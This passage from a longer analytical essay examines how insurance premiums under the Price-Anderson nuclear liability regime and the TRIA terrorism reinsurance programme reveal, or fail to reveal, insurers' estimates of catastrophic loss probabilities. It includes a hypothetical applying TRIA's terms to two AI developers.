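Under Price-Anderson, the operator's insurance and the retrospective premiums cover anyone liable for an accident at a nuclear plant, even if that is the company that designed the reactor, made a valve or maintained the pumps. This arrangement is known as channelling. After the Three Mile Island accident, the cover protected the plant's owners and the firms that had supplied its equipment, engineering and maintenance.

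Under most international nuclear treaties, victims can hold only the operator liable. The Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) explains that the US system differs because it builds on each state's ordinary liability law. Victims may sue a reactor's designer, but the operator's cover pays the claim. If the NRC finds that a large release of radiation has caused, or will probably cause, substantial damage off the site, victims do not have to prove fault and defendants lose most of their usual legal defences, so liability is close to strict.

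Channelling concentrates the insured risk, and therefore its pricing, in one place. Ordinary property and liability policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents, so the premiums paid by a valve maker or a neighbouring homeowner contain no estimate of them, and any private estimate of the risk to the public has to come from ANI. A supplier's share of the risk can affect ANI's premium, but the operator pays that premium, so the supplier has less reason to make safer parts unless operators demand them.

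### Duke Power and the 2065 extension

In 1973 an environmental group, a labour union and 40 people living near two planned nuclear plants in North and South Carolina sued the NRC and the plants' owner, Duke Power. They argued that the liability cap was unconstitutional. A district court agreed, but all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court voted to reverse its decision in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978). Three of them objected that the courts should not have reached the constitutional question.

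The majority considered the cap a rational way to attract private companies into nuclear power. Burger conceded that any figure would be somewhat arbitrary. The majority accepted $560 million because a larger loss seemed extremely unlikely and because Congress had committed itself to act if one occurred. That commitment was unfunded, and victims would depend on it for losses above the cap.

The district court had also found that the cap encouraged carelessness. Burger replied that the cap did not weaken the NRC's licensing process and that a utility would itself suffer perhaps the largest losses in an accident. The Three Mile Island accident nine months later supported the second point. Its clean-up cost about $973 million, nearly fourteen times what insurers paid for liability claims and legal expenses. The argument is weaker for an accident like Fukushima, where the harm to the public would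 exceed what most utilities could pay.

The Court defended the cap on the ground that, without the Act, victims could have sued for all their losses, but the company's money might have run out before all of them were paid. The majority considered an assured $560 million, with no need to prove fault after a severe accident, a fair substitute for that uncertain right.

Whether the plaintiffs could sue depended on what would have happened without the Act. The Court accepted the lower court's finding that Duke Power would probably not have completed and run the plants. That finding rested largely on testimony from company officials, who stood to gain from the cap, although they had said much the same in 1957 and 1975. The finding is reasonable evidence that utilities would not have built reactors with unlimited liability, but it does not show what insurers would have charged for a higher limit.

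Congress has since extended the Act several times, most recently in the Further Consolidated Appropriations Act of 2024, which moved the expiry date by 40 years to December 31, 2065. The draft that Hanson approved had recommended an extension of only ten years, so that Congress could reconsider the arrangement as old plants closed and new designs appeared. The expiry date affects only new reactors, because any reactor covered by then keeps its protection for as long as it operates.

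## What nuclear premiums reveal despite the cap

The liability cap keeps the largest losses out of nuclear premiums, but private insurers have priced smaller losses since 1957. Trout argues that these prices were better estimates of the risk than the government's own. In 1975 the government's Reactor Safety Study estimated that a core melt, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts, would happen once in 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year). A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years.

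The insurers probably did better, at least at first, but the best evidence for this is a calculation made before the Three Mile Island accident.

### Denenberg's calculation

In November 1973 Herbert Denenberg, once Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, testified at a licensing hearing for the Three Mile Island plant. He inferred the chance of an accident from liability insurance premiums. In *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*, Wood (1981) extended the calculation to every layer of the policy.

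Insurers then sold up to $95 million of cover, and each additional million cost less than the one before until the price levelled off at $1,000. Denenberg assumed that 42% of the premium went on expenses and the other 58% was expected payout, so the top million dollars of cover had an expected payout of $580 a year. Since that cover pays only if the loss is large enough to reach it, the implied annual chance of such a loss was 0.058%, or about 1 in 1,700.

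| Layer of liability cover, 1973 | Price per $1 million | Implied yearly chance of a loss that large |
|---|---|---|
| First $1 million | $32,500 | 1 in 53 |
| $1 million to $5 million | $16,250 | 1 in 106 |
| $5 million to $10 million | $6,500 | 1 in 265 |
| $10 million to $20 million | $3,250 | 1 in 531 |
| $20 million to $40 million | $1,625 | 1 in 1,061 |
| $40 million to $95 million | $1,000 | 1 in 1,724 |

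In 1979, after US reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years, Three Mile Island provided a test. Insurers had settled the damage claims for $25 million when Wood wrote. The 1973 prices imply an accident of that size about once in 1,060 reactor-years, while the Reactor Safety Study implies one in 33,000. If the study had been right, the chance of seeing such an accident within 500 reactor-years would have been only 1.5%. On the insurers' figure it would have been about 38%. (The bill eventually reached $71 million with legal expenses. The 1973 prices give about a 25% chance of an accident that large.)

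A single accident is limited evidence, but it favours the insurers' estimate by roughly 25 to 1. The comparison is fair because it uses the same amount of damage for both estimates and prices that insurers set before the accident.

Insurers seem to have set four of the six prices by a rule of thumb rather than by judging the risk of each layer separately. From the second layer to the fifth, the price per million is exactly a half, a fifth, a tenth and a twentieth of the price of the first million. The last price is a minimum charge. The general manager of the insurance pools said that no company would tie up its resources for less than $1,000 per million. Denenberg's 1 in 1,700 is derived from this minimum, which insurers would have charged even if they had thought the chance was 1 in 10,000.

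### The 1981 study

In *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981) examined what reactor owners would have to pay to insure one another against the cost of dismantling a plant after an accident. They inferred the probability of such an accident from the premiums for existing nuclear policies.

They doubted that the prices of individual layers meant anything, because the law made operators buy the whole policy. They therefore used the total premium:

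P = R × F × (1 − N) / (S × A)

Here P is the yearly probability of a major accident, R is the premium, N is the share of the premium spent on expenses, F is the share of expected losses that comes from major accidents, and S is the average payout per major accident. A adjusts for investment income, refunds and similar features of the policy.

For liability insurance, the average premium for a site with one reactor was $380,000 and the expense share was 30%. The researchers counted an accident as major if it cost insurers at least $25 million. Given the policy limit of $160 million, they put the average payout between $73 million and $93 million. They set F at 99% because all reactor accidents other than Three Mile Island had together cost the liability insurers less than $350,000. Before the adjustments in A, these figures imply one major accident in about 280 to 350 reactor-years. After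 making the adjustments and doing the same for property insurance, Chernick and colleagues settled on about one in 400 reactor-years, with extremes of one in 750 and one in 200.

This figure covers accidents that would cost liability insurers at least $25 million or use up a plant's property insurance. Chernick and colleagues considered these roughly comparable to accidents that permanently close a reactor and leave it unusually contaminated. The Reactor Safety Study's 1 in 20,000 is for core melts, and the study expected most of them to cause less than $1 million of damage to other people's property. An accident that the study did not count can also lead to large claims, and Chernick and colleagues suggest that the Three Mile Island settlement may be an example.

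This mismatch alone probably doesn't explain the gap between the two estimates. Even if every core melt used up the whole $160 million policy, the study's probability would justify a premium of only about $12,700, a thirtieth of the actual average. Chernick and colleagues list other possible reasons: the study may have been biased, their own model of premiums may have left something out, or insurers may have had different information or opinions.

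A more serious problem is that the premiums date from 1981, two years after Three Mile Island. By then anyone could have estimated the risk by counting accidents. US light-water reactors, the standard commercial type, had run for 517 reactor-years, or 416 excluding the small early plants, with one accident of the relevant kind. An estimate of 1 in 400 from the premiums adds little to that record.

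However, insurers may not have changed their estimate of the risk much after Three Mile Island. The 1973 prices total $250,000 for $95 million of cover, or 0.26% of the limit, and the average in 1981 was 0.24%. Putting the 1973 premium into the 1981 formula, with Denenberg's expense share and an average payout of $60 million, gives about 1 in 420 before any adjustment. Most of the difference between Denenberg's 1 in 1,700 and the later 1 in 400 therefore comes from the method. But the later method uses facts about the accident that nobody had in 1973, including the $25 million threshold and the 99% share.

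### Comparing the estimates with later accidents

Trout writes that a 1992 NRC document shows the insurers' estimate was the more accurate one. The document, *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* (Taylor, 1992), is a memo and staff report by the commission's executive director for operations. Taylor wrote it to explain how the risk had changed since the 1970s, and it does not mention insurance.

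NRC staff estimated how likely each fire, pump failure or other mishap at US reactors was to have led to core damage, then added up the probabilities for each year. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant accounted for 93% of the 1975 total, and a loss of cooling water at Rancho Seco for 86% of the 1978 total. Three Mile Island, where the core was damaged, contributed almost all of the 1979 total. Nothing as dangerous happened in the 1980s. The staff gave much of the credit to changes the NRC required after Three Mile Island, such as improvements that made the backup water supply to the steam generators 5 to 100 times as reliable.

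Taylor was confident about the downward trend but warned that the absolute level of risk remained very uncertain. For example, the staff had used generic data for many plants and had left out earthquakes and floods. The report therefore supports the view that reactors were riskier in the 1970s than in the 1980s, and the near misses it describes make a high estimate for the 1970s plausible, but it cannot show that 1 in 400 was right.

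Worldwide accident counts give a more direct comparison. In 2011 the physicist Thomas Cochran counted one core-damage accident per 1,309 reactor-years, according to Fuller Treacy Money's *Physicist Reviews Nuclear Meltdowns*. Some of those accidents happened at types of reactor that no longer operate commercially. After the Fukushima disaster, Rose and Sweeting estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years. By Cochran's count, the premium-based estimate of 1 in 400 was about three times too high and the Reactor Safety Study's 1 in 20,000 was about fifteen times too low. By Rose and Sweeting's estimate, the premium-based figure was about nine times too high and the government study's was about five times too low, so the government study was closer.

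The later American record fits the insurers' pricing less well. US reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1981 without another core melt. At a rate of 1 in 400 per reactor-year, there should have been about ten accidents that closed a reactor. Perhaps the risk was that high in the 1970s and then fell, as the NRC's analysis suggests. In that case premiums should have fallen too, but the price of a dollar of cover has hardly changed in half a century, even though the plants have become much safer. The average premium in 2025 was $1.1 million for $500 million of cover, or 0.22% of the limit.

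### Other reasons for a high premium

Insurers could have charged the same premiums while believing the risk was lower than 1 in 400. Wood points out that Denenberg's method assumes insurers earn no more than normal profits and demand no extra payment for bearing risk. Chernick and colleagues also assume no extra payment for risk, beyond any the expense share might already include.

In 1980, the most insurers could lose from one accident, under liability and property policies combined, was $460 million, and foreign reinsurers would have paid half. The remaining $230 million was about 4% of a year's profits for the large American insurers in the sample, and well under 1% of their net worth. Most of the 1979 annual reports from members of ANI, the insurance pool, barely mentioned Three Mile Island.

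This shows that insurers could easily have afforded the loss, but they may still have charged for not knowing how likely it was. Even a moderate charge greatly changes the inferred probability. Under the simple pricing rule described earlier, in which the insurer raises the true probability to the power of two thirds, a price that seems to imply a 1 in 400 chance would come from an insurer who believed the chance was 1 in 8,000. That belief would be closer to the Reactor Safety Study's figure than to 1 in 400.

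Monopoly profit could also explain the price, since ANI has no competitor in liability insurance. The property market offers a partial check, because about 40% of operating reactors bought their property cover from Nuclear Mutual Limited, a mutual owned by the utilities. A mutual has no reason to overcharge its own members. Nuclear Mutual charged about $1.4 million for $375 million of cover, or 0.37% of the limit, which is within the 0.33% to 0.58% range of ANI's property rates. Monopoly profit is therefore unlikely to explain most of the price. The check isn't conclusive, because the mutual could demand up to 14 times the annual premium from its members after an accident and returned unused money when there was none. Allowing for these features, Chernick and colleagues could only narrow the probability implied by its premium to between 1 in 2,173 and 1 in 277.

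ANI also pays refunds. Under the plan that Chernick and colleagues describe, it held the part of each liability premium meant for losses and returned whatever remained after ten years. By the time of *Price-Anderson Act: the insurance industry's view*, the pools had returned $9.7 million of $12.7 million in premiums, or about three-quarters. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), the draft report that the NRC's chairman approved, lists refunds through 2018. The headline premium is therefore partly a deposit, and the true price of cover may have fallen over the long period without accidents even though the headline rate did not. Refunds also give an insurer less reason to avoid overestimating the risk, because it returns much of the excess premium and, if it has no competitors, loses no customers in the meantime.

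Trout also cites as evidence of accurate pricing that the pool has been profitable and that its members have been passing less of the risk to reinsurers. The profits show that insurers did not charge too little, but insurers would also have profited if they had charged several times too much.

### How insurers rate individual sites

Comparing one site's premium with another's avoids some of these problems, as long as ANI applies the same loading to every plant.

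ANI inspects the sites it insures and gives each an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the base premium. Citing John Gudgel's 2022 work, Trout reports that this factor correlates with the NRC's reports on the same plants. It also correlates with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's inspection body, which usually keeps its scores private.

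These correlations are good evidence that insurers distinguish safer plants from more dangerous ones when they set rates. They are weaker evidence that insurers know anything the regulator doesn't, because some of the agreement may come from ANI's inspectors reading the NRC's public reports. Agreement between three sets of inspectors also does not show that any of them can predict a rare accident, because too few accidents have happened to check.

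An outsider would have trouble inferring a site's safety rating from its premium alone. In 1981 liability premiums for sites with one reactor ranged from $273,000 to $750,000, but most of the variation came from the reactor's size and from the number of people and the value of property nearby. Chernick and colleagues show that the accident rate implied by a premium also depends on the assumed loss. If an accident at the site with the highest premium would cost the insurer $73 million, the premium implies one accident every 140 reactor-years. If the site is near a city, where any large accident would use up the $160 million policy, the same premium implies less than half that rate, or one every 308 reactor-years.

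The extra charge for being near a city is information about the size of losses, but only up to the policy limit.

### The value of the liability cap

Wood thought Three Mile Island showed that it was rash for the government to keep overriding the private market's assessment of nuclear power, since the government's estimates had been wrong by orders of magnitude and the insurers' by a factor of two. But the accident tested the insurers' estimate for $25 million of damage, and the cap at the time mattered only for losses above $560 million.

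The expected loss above the cap is often called the Price-Anderson subsidy, because operators would have to bear it, or pay someone else to, if their liability were unlimited. Dubin and Rothwell estimated its value in 1990, Heyes and Liston-Heyes corrected their estimate in 1998, and the Congressional Budget Office made its own in 2008. Any such estimate requires a probability for each size of loss above the cap. The figures Wood collected show how much the estimate depends on where those probabilities come from.

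The Reactor Safety Study provides one set of estimates. Its worst accident has a one-in-a-billion chance per reactor-year and would cause $14 billion of property damage. Wood's allowance for deaths and illness brings the total to about $23 billion. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of nuclear power, produced another set by raising the study's probabilities 20-fold and increasing the numbers of deaths and illnesses.

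Wood also considers multiplying all of the study's probabilities by 66, the factor by which it had underestimated the chance of an accident like Three Mile Island. This is the most natural way to estimate the tail from evidence about frequency, but it works only if the study was right about how much rarer large accidents are than small ones. A $25 million accident provides no information about that.

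The last two rows of the table extend the 1973 premiums beyond the policy limit. Between $5 million and $40 million, those prices imply that losses twice as large are half as likely. Above $40 million, the price per million stays constant, as if all larger losses were equally likely. One could extend either pattern up to the study's worst accident.

| Source of the probabilities | Expected yearly loss above $560 million, per reactor (1970s dollars) |
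|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study | about $4,000 |
| Reactor Safety Study, with all probabilities multiplied by 66 | about $300,000 |
| Union of Concerned Scientists | about $500,000 |
| 1973 premiums, if losses twice as large are half as likely | about $100,000 |
| 1973 premiums, if the chance stays at 1 in 1,700 | about $13 million |

The two estimates from premiums differ by a factor of 130, although both use the same policy from the same insurers. The higher one is hard to take seriously because it treats a minimum charge as a probability. The lower one looks more reasonable, but it depends on the round fractions insurers used to price losses of a few million dollars.

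Both estimates also depend on the assumed size of the largest accident. If the worst case were $1 trillion instead of $23 billion, the lower estimate would double to about $200,000 a year and the higher one would rise to about $580 million. We can't use the premiums to choose between these worst cases, because insurers who would pay at most $95 million had no reason to consider how far losses might exceed that amount.

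## How TRIA reinsures terrorism and what insurers charge

Before September 11, 2001, commercial insurance in the United States normally included terrorism at no extra cost. The attacks that day caused insured losses of about $60 billion in today's money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026). Reinsurers paid about two thirds of that. Congress created TRIA's reinsurance programme in November 2002 to restore the cover insurers had withdrawn. It intended the programme to last three years but has extended it four times.

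The insurers of a nuclear plant pay at most $500 million for an accident. TRIA leaves insurers with part of much larger losses, so terrorism premiums could contain more information about rare, extreme losses than nuclear premiums do. Insurers pay nothing in advance for the federal reinsurance, which has never paid a claim because no Treasury Secretary has certified an attack.

### From the attack to the federal payment

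Insurers must offer terrorism cover with most kinds of commercial property and casualty insurance, including fire, general liability and workers' compensation. Its terms must not differ materially from those for other losses under the same policy. TRIA does not set a price, and businesses may decline the offer or negotiate narrower cover. Workers' compensation is an exception, because state law requires it to cover terrorism and allows no policy limit.

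After an attack, insurers pay their policyholders first and then apply to the Treasury. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), which the Treasury sends to Congress every two years, describes the steps:

1. The Treasury Secretary certifies the attack as an act of terrorism.
2. The insurance industry's losses from certified attacks that year must exceed $200 million, the programme trigger.
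3. Each insurer pays its own losses up to a deductible, which is 20% of its premiums in the eligible kinds of insurance in the previous year.
4. The Treasury pays 80% of the insurer's losses above the deductible, and the insurer pays the other 20%.
5. Payments stop when the industry's insured losses for the year reach $100 billion. Insurers that have met their deductibles owe nothing for losses above that ceiling, so policyholders bear them.
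6. The Treasury recovers some or all of its money through surcharges on later policies (recoupment).

To certify an attack, the Secretary must consult the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. The attack must be violent or dangerous to life, property or infrastructure, and its purpose must be to coerce the public or influence the government. It must also cause more than $5 million in insured losses and result in damage in the United States, with a few exceptions such as attacks on American aircraft. The text of the law in the House Committee on Financial Services' *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026) makes the decision final and bars courts from reviewing it.

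An insurer therefore has to predict both how likely an attack is and how a future Secretary will classify it. The classification is especially hard to predict for cyberattacks. In *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act*, a statement to Congress from its audit agency, Naamane (2025) points out that ransomware attackers may want only money, and that an attack on an American company's server abroad may not count as damage in the United States.

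The trigger can also leave an insurer without federal help. If a small insurer with a $10 million deductible loses $150 million in an attack that costs other insurers nothing, it has to pay the whole amount because the industry's total losses are below the $200 million trigger.

### Who pays for an attack

Suppose an insurer with $1 billion of eligible premium suffers a $1.2 billion loss in a certified attack. Its deductible is $200 million. It also pays 20% of the remaining $1 billion, another $200 million, for a total of $400 million. The Treasury pays the other $800 million.

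The Treasury must then work out how much to recover. It compares the losses that insurers have covered without federal reimbursement with a retention amount, which is the three-year average of all insurers' combined deductibles and is $58.7 billion for 2026. If insurers have covered less than that, the Treasury must collect 140% of the difference. If the industry's total losses were below $58.7 billion, the Treasury must instead collect 140% of what it paid out.

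In this example, if no other insurer suffered losses, the Treasury would have to collect $1.12 billion, $320 million more than it paid. The surcharge applies to all eligible policies, including those of businesses that declined terrorism cover. Eligible premiums came to $327 billion in 2025, so the surcharge would be about 0.34% of one year's premiums. At a uniform rate, customers of the insurer that suffered the loss would pay only about $3.4 million of the $1.12 billion.

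The table extends the calculation to larger attacks. It assumes the affected insurers collect a tenth of all eligible premiums, which gives them a combined deductible of $6.5 billion.

| Insured loss ($ billion) | Insurers pay | Treasury pays at first | Surcharges the Treasury must collect | Policyholders left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15.2 | 34.8 | 48.7 | 0 |
| 100 | 25.2 | 74.8 | 46.9 | 0 |
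| 500 | 25.2 | 74.8 | 46.9 | 400 |

After a $50 billion attack, the Treasury would collect about $14 billion more than it had spent. For attacks of up to $58.7 billion, the programme therefore works like a loan to insurers that commercial policyholders nationwide repay with an extra 40%. Taxpayers bear a lasting cost only after larger attacks. After a $100 billion attack, that cost would be about $28 billion, although the Treasury may choose to recover more through an additional surcharge of up to 3%.

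As with the retrospective premiums in nuclear insurance, nobody has to estimate in advance how much each policyholder adds to the risk. The Treasury may vary the surcharge by region and type of insurance, but it doesn't have to charge a likely target more than its neighbours.

The federal share also depends on how widely an attack's losses are spread among insurers. Insurers' deductibles now total about $65 billion. If a $50 billion attack hit every insurer in proportion to its premiums, none would exceed its deductible and the Treasury would pay nothing. Real attacks destroy particular buildings, which concentrates losses on the companies insuring them, so the federal share would probably be substantial.

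Congress has shifted losses from the government to insurers. The deductible was only 7% of premiums in 2003, and the federal share of losses above it fell from 85% to 80% between 2015 and 2020. The retention amount has more than doubled from $27.5 billion in 2014. In a calculation Naamane describes, a $50 billion attack under the 2014 rules would have left the government with about $23 billion in unrecovered costs after mandatory recoupment. Under today's rules, the government would recover all it paid.

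### The two developers under TRIA's terms

Suppose a programme like TRIA covered AI accidents, with a $1 billion deductible, a 20% private share above it and a $100 billion ceiling. As before, developer A has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $1 billion loss, and developer B has a 0.9% chance of that loss and a 0.1% chance of a $500 billion one. If the policies have no limits of their own, the insurer's expected payout can be written with the layer formula used earlier. For a loss X, in billions of dollars,

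expected private payout = ∫₀¹ P(X > x) dx + 0.2 × ∫₁¹⁰⁰ P(X > x) dx

The first integral is $10 million for both A and B, because each has a 1% chance of using up the deductible. The second integral is zero for A. For B it is 0.1% of $99 billion, or $99 million, and the insurer pays a fifth of that, or $19.8 million. B's expected private payout is therefore $29.8 million, about three times A's.

Premiums under TRIA's terms would show that B is more dangerous than A, which premiums under a $1 billion policy limit would not. But B's expected harm is 51 times A's, and the premiums would not reflect most of that difference.

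| Size of B's worst accident | B's expected harm ($ million a year) | Expected private payout ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 19 | 11.8 |
| $50 billion | 59 | 19.8 |
| $100 billion | 109 | 29.8 |
| $500 billion | 509 | 29.8 |
| $5 trillion | 5,009 | 29.8 |

When the worst-case loss grows but stays below TRIA's $100 billion cap, the premium rises by only a fifth as much as the expected harm. Growth beyond the cap doesn't change the premium.

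The insurer would also need enough money to pay. An insurer with a $1 billion deductible has $5 billion of eligible premium, and B's worst accident would cost it $20.8 billion. If it had only $10 billion and priced only the losses it could pay, B's price would fall to $19 million.

Terrorism insurers deal with this problem partly by reinsuring their share privately. For 2023 they reported $76.6 billion of private reinsurance for a single terrorist attack. In 2025 about 69% of such reinsurance covered losses above the deductible, of which insurers pay 20%. Both figures exclude captives, which are insurers that companies set up to insure themselves. So private companies do accept some of the risk of extreme terrorism losses for money. But it is hard to learn much from their prices, because many reinsurers cover terrorism under contracts that are mainly for hurricanes and other natural disasters.

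Premiums don't reflect the risk of attacks that a policy excludes, and these can include some of the worst. Nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks are the most likely to cause very large losses, according to the Congressional Research Service, and insurers can exclude them where state law permits. TRIA doesn't restore the excluded cover, because the Treasury reimburses insurers only for claims they owe. Reinsurers usually exclude such attacks too. Workers' compensation insurers can't exclude them, so their premiums are among the few that might reflect a private estimate of the risk.

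### What insurers charge

Businesses usually buy terrorism cover as part of a policy that also covers fire, storms or lawsuits. Some buy a standalone policy for terrorism only, often because their property is a likely target. Standalone policies that qualify for federal reinsurance brought in $621 million in 2025, or 13.1% of all terrorism premium in the programme. Total terrorism premium was therefore about $4.7 billion, roughly 1.5% of the $327 billion that insurers collected for all eligible insurance. The Federal Insurance Office estimates that insurers other than captives have collected $64.1 billion for terrorism cover since 2003. They have paid nothing for certified attacks and have kept all of that premium except what they spent on expenses and reinsurance.

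When insurers charge separately for terrorism cover within a broader policy, the charge averages between 2.3% and 2.8% of the policy's premium. In 2025 this cover cost only $27 for each $1 million of policy limits, while standalone terrorism cover within the programme cost $554. Nuclear liability insurance costs about $2,200 per $1 million.

The twentyfold difference between $27 and $554 is probably the clearest sign that insurers distinguish between more and less likely targets. It also helps explain why qualifying standalone policies bring in 13.1% of the premium but account for only about 1% of the property limits.

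For a policy costing $27 per million of cover, dividing the premium by the policy limit, as before, implies that the chance of a loss that uses up the policy is at most about 1 in 37,000 a year, averaged over all such policies. But that bound assumes the insurer pays the whole loss. Under TRIA, an insurer that has already met its deductible pays only a fifth of further losses, so the same price would be consistent with a chance of up to 1 in 7,400. For standalone cover, the bound is between 1 in 1,800 and 1 in 360, depending on how much of the loss the insurer pays. An outsider would need to know the insurer's deductible, and how many of its other policyholders the same attack would hit, to tell where in that range the bound falls.

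Two insurers that agree about the risk can also charge different prices for the same building because their deductibles differ. If an attack destroys a $300 million building and does no other damage, an insurer with $10 billion of eligible premium has a $2 billion deductible and pays the full $300 million. An insurer with $500 million of eligible premium has a $100 million deductible and pays $140 million. If both put the yearly chance of the attack at 1 in 10,000, their expected yearly payouts are $30,000 and $14,000.

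Some insurers sell standalone policies that don't qualify for federal reinsurance. These pay for terrorism as the policy defines it, whether or not the Secretary certifies the attack, and they brought in $212 million in 2025. Large American insurers charged an average of about $41,600 per policy outside the programme and $18,000 inside it. They might charge more outside it because they go without the Treasury's 80% reimbursement, but those policies may also have higher limits, which the Treasury does not collect data on.

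### How prices vary with place and sector

Average terrorism charges are between 1% and 1.5% of the policy premium in the cheapest states and 3% or more in the most expensive. Some of this variation may have nothing to do with terrorism. Insurers often quote the charge as a percentage of the total premium, so anything that raises the rest of the premium also raises the terrorism charge. For example, two similar office buildings might both be charged 2.5%, but one has a premium of $100,000 and the other has a premium of $300,000 because it is on a hurricane coast. Their terrorism charges would be $2,500 and $7,500, even if both were equally likely to be attacked.

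The percentages have also barely changed over time. They averaged 2.6% to 3.0% between 2019 and 2021, and the Federal Insurance Office considers recent pricing consistent with that of the past decade. Yet insurers' share of losses above the deductible rose from 15% to 20% between 2015 and 2020. If prices closely followed insurers' expected payouts from very large attacks, they should have risen a little. Insurers may have come to see attacks as less likely over the same period, but a habit of charging a few percent would explain the stable prices equally well.

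The Federal Insurance Office compares cities by take-up, the share of policies or of insured value that includes terrorism cover. In 2025, businesses in 26 large metropolitan areas had terrorism cover for 50% of their insured property value, compared with 52% elsewhere. This is surprising if attacks are expected mainly in big cities, but higher prices there may discourage some buyers, or owners may choose to cover only part of a building's value. By region, take-up on the same measure is 52% in the Northeast and 35% in the South and West.

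Places of worship pay about 3.6% of their premiums for terrorism cover, compared with 2.2% for policyholders overall, and 72% of them, measured by premium, have the cover. A higher risk of attack seems the more likely explanation for both the higher cost and the higher take-up, although the Federal Insurance Office suggests that the take-up could explain the cost.

Nationally, take-up depends heavily on the measure. The figures below leave out workers' compensation, where it is always 100%.

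| Share with terrorism cover | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| By number of policies | about 80% | 76% |
| By premium | 63% | 56% |
| By property limits | 75% | 41% |
| By liability limits | 68% | 77% |

Most businesses have some terrorism cover, but most insured property value now has none within the programme. An advisory committee to the Treasury has suggested that part of the decline in coverage may reflect businesses moving their cover between types of insurer. Where an owner has declined the cover altogether, no insurer has agreed to bear the loss, and there is no premium from which to estimate it.

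### Policies with no charge

Insurers make no separate charge for terrorism cover on about 31% of the insurance that includes it, measured by premium. That share ranges from under 20% in some states to over 60% in others.

Federal reinsurance cannot fully explain a zero charge for terrorism coverage. The Treasury's promise to share larger losses reduces the insurer's expected payout, but not to zero, because the insurer still pays every claim up to its deductible. For an insurer with $10 billion of eligible premium, the deductible is the first $2 billion of losses in a year.

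One possible explanation is that the expected payout is too small to be worth charging for. A rural hardware shop might pay $5,000 a year for its whole policy, and a fair price for the terrorism part might be a dollar or two. Another is that the insurer has included the cost in the rest of the premium. TRIA requires insurers to disclose what they charge for terrorism, but an insurer that covers ten kinds of loss for one price has some freedom in how it divides that price, so part of what the shop's owner pays for fire cover might really be for terrorism.

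The insurer might also have given the risk little thought. Before September 11, too, commercial policies covered terrorism at no charge, and the attacks then caused insurers and their reinsurers some of the largest insured losses in American history. Insurers now have much better reason to think about terrorism, and they report their exposure to the Treasury every year. But the earlier experience shows that insurers can charge nothing for a risk even when the potential loss is very large.

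What a zero charge means depends on which explanation is correct. If the risk is negligible, zero is roughly accurate. If the cost is in the rest of the premium, an estimate exists but outsiders can't see it. If the insurer has ignored the risk, there is no estimate. The disclosed charge can't distinguish these cases, but comparing the total prices of similar policies with and without terrorism cover might separate the second from the other two.

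### The federal cost estimate and the extension to 2034

The current programme expires on December 31, 2027. On June 29, 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend it to the end of 2034. The vote was 373 to 15, according to APPA, the trade association of publicly owned electric utilities. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would increase federal spending and revenues by several billion dollars each and reduce the deficit by more than $1 billion, according to that day's Congressional Record (2026).

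Free reinsurance would save the government money, probably because the Treasury must collect 140% of what it pays after all but the largest attacks. For example, if the expected payments were $3 billion and surcharges eventually recovered 140% of them, the government would gain $1.2 billion.

The estimate puts an official figure on the federal share, but it is a single national figure, and no insurer or building owner pays it in advance. It also combines gains from moderate attacks with losses from extreme ones, so the programme could be forecast to reduce the deficit on average and still cost taxpayers tens of billions of dollars after a $100 billion attack.

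The House bill would raise the minimum loss for certification from $5 million to $10 million for attacks from 2029 onward. It would also require the Treasury Secretary to give public notice within 30 days of starting a review and normally to decide within another 90 days, though this could be extended to a year after the damage. The deadlines would give insurers a better idea of when they will learn whether they have federal cover. The higher threshold would hardly matter for catastrophes, since the Treasury pays nothing until the industry's losses pass $200 million.

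The bill leaves that trigger, the 20% deductible, the 80% federal share and the $100 billion ceiling unchanged. The committee voted 49 to 2 against an amendment that would have cut the federal share to 70%, raised the trigger to $250 million and ordered a study of charging insurers a fee. In the earlier example, a 70% federal share would have raised developer B's expected private payout from $29.8 million to $39.7 million.

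The Senate passed its own extension to 2034 by unanimous consent on September 28 (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). As introduced in April, the Senate bill extended the programme without changing anything else. The House and Senate versions still differed on key thresholds after the vote (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*), so neither had become law by the end of September. Insurers wanted Congress to agree on a single bill before 2027 (Recamara, 2026, *Insurers press Congress to settle TRIA differences before year-end*). Senators had also offered their version as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which would give it another route to passage.

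Insurers have reason to want an early decision, because a policy that starts in mid-2027 would still be in force when the current programme expires. Before past deadlines, a coalition of commercial policyholders saw insurers add clauses that would cancel terrorism cover if TRIA lapsed during the policy. Congress let the programme lapse once, for 12 days in January 2015.

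## Would insurers price the tail without a backstop?

Premise 3 of the argument about backstops is that insurers would have priced the worst losses if the government had not taken them over. Terrorism cover is a partial test, because American insurers provided it without a federal programme until November 2002.

### Terrorism insurance before TRIA

For most of that time, insurers charged nothing for terrorism cover. Even after a bomb at the World Trade Center killed six people and caused $725 million in insured damage in 1993, they neither excluded terrorism from their policies nor worked out a price for it, according to *Corporate Demand for Insurance* (Michel-Kerjan, Raschky and Kunreuther, 2010). Warren Buffett, whose company Berkshire Hathaway is a large insurer and reinsurer, later told shareholders that the industry had covered terrorist acts and "received no additional premium for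 doing so". There was no federal programme at the time, so a backstop cannot explain the missing price.

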